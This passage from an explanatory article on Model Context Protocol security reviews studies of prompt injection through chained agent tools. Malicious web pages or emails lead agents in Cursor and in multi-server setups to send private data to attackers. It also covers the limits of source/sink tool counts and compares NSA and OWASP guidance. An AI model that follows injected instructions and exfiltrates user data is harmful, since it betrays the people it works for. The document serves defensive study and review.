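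The researchers then built ten chains of three popular tools and tried each chain ten times in Cursor, which they set to run tools without asking. Each attempt began with a routine request that led the model to read a malicious page or email. Of the 100 attempts, 36 sent private data to the attacker, and nine of the ten chains worked at least once. The most successful chain fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email. The one that never worked would have hidden a work plan in the name of a music collection. The researchers concluded that a model is easier to lead from one tool to another when the tools have related purposes.

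The choice of model also mattered. In a separate test, the web-page chain failed in all 75 attempts against GPT-5 and all 75 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but succeeded in more than 70% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. All of these models are now old. The test used three fixed styles of prompt, so it doesn't show how the stronger models would have done against an attacker who kept adjusting the wording.

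### The analysis of 1,384 tools

A more recent count, from October 2026, comes from a post on the developer site dev.to, which Blanco summarizes. The author used the open-source program AgentSploit to analyze the source code of 28 MCP servers written in Python. According to agentsploit's *Offensive security framework for AI agents and MCP servers*, the program labels tools as sources, pivots or sinks and maps the paths between them. A source brings in outside content, and a sink does something with real effects.

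Of the 1,384 tools, 239 were sources and 384 were sinks. Fifty-nine (about 4%) were both. Fourteen of the 28 servers offered a source and a sink to the same agent.

The figure of 59 is uncertain because the labels, as Blanco describes them, depend on the names of tools and arguments. A tool counts as a source if its name is a word such as "fetch" or "search", or if it takes an argument such as `url` or `path`. It counts as a sink if its name is a word such as "send" or "delete", or if it takes an argument such as `command` or `query`. By these rules, a harmless tool named `search` with a `query` argument would count as both. The rules could also miss a tool that publishes text under a name like `create_issue`. Three servers added no tools to the count because they register their tools in their own way, a common problem with static detection.

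Zhao and colleagues examined a far larger number of tools and found only six that both took in outside content and sent data out. They counted a tool only after running it, and their third property covers sending data but not other changes, so the two results don't show whether such tools have become more common. A reviewer can use the 59 as a list of functions to read first, but someone still has to check what each one does.

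### The 78.3% figure for five servers

Articles about MCP sometimes warn that connecting five servers gives attackers a 78.3% chance of success. The figure comes from an experiment by Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, in which the attacker already controlled one of the servers:

| Connected servers, one hostile | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
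| 5 | 78.3% |

The result therefore doesn't apply to a company with five servers, none of them malicious. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The paper doesn't report how many attacks it ran with each number of servers. The figure for one server is also identical to the paper's overall result for instructions hidden in data, so it may come from a different kind of attack than the other three figures. More servers plausibly give an attacker more to exploit, but this experiment can't show how much more.

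Maloyan and Namiot also measured how keeping servers apart affects attack success and task completion. With no separation, 61.3% of attacks that crossed from one server to another succeeded, and the assistant completed 94.2% of its tasks. Blocking all data flow between servers cut the attack success rate to 8.7%, but the assistant then completed only 61.8% of its tasks. Asking the user before each transfer gave an attack success rate of 31.7% and a task completion rate of 87.4%, on the assumption that users read the requests carefully. An instruction in the system prompt never to pass data between servers without confirmation only reduced the attack success rate to 47.2%.

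A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by separating only the tools that are risky in combination. For example, the host could allow data to move freely until the assistant reads outside content, and from then on require approval for any tool that can send data out. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, and sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only certain destinations. This proxy wouldn't stop the `add_note` attack, because the stolen address never leaves the company's own product.

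### The NSA guidance and the OWASP list

NSA (2026) released its MCP guidance on 20 May 2026. OWASP's MCP Top 10 is a list of risks with a short description of each. The two cover many of the same problems, but the NSA gives a reviewer more specific instructions:

| Subject | NSA guidance | OWASP MCP Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Audit server code under the organization's strictest review profile | Names tampered dependencies as a risk |
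| Parameters | Check values, ranges and context | Warns about commands built from untrusted input |
| Running a tool | Isolate it and block files and networks it doesn't need | Warns about permissions that grow over time |
| Output | Inspect it before passing it to the next tool | Warns about instructions hidden in retrieved text |
| Unapproved servers | Scan the network for them regularly | Lists "Shadow MCP Servers" as a risk |
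| Inventory | Recommends one | No explicit request in the overview |

The NSA recommends that an organization keep "a clear inventory of all deployed MCP agents and tools", with their versions, patch history and known security concerns, so that it can respond when someone discloses a vulnerability. An inventory with only these details would not show who can call a tool or in which contexts it runs.

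OWASP's overview describes shadow servers as those operating outside an organization's formal security governance. A team can hardly recognize them without a list of approved servers, but the overview doesn't recommend keeping one. OWASP's API list, by contrast, has a separate entry for poor inventory management.

Both documents are about MCP, so a team that followed only them could miss tools in a host's own code, such as `issue_refund`. The NSA wrote its guidance before MCP dropped sessions in July 2026, so its advice about session IDs now applies mainly to older servers. The NSA also recommends several MCP scanners for finding open or vulnerable servers. These can help a team find servers it didn't know about, but someone should still read the code before approving or rejecting a tool, given the unreliable ratings Schipper describes.
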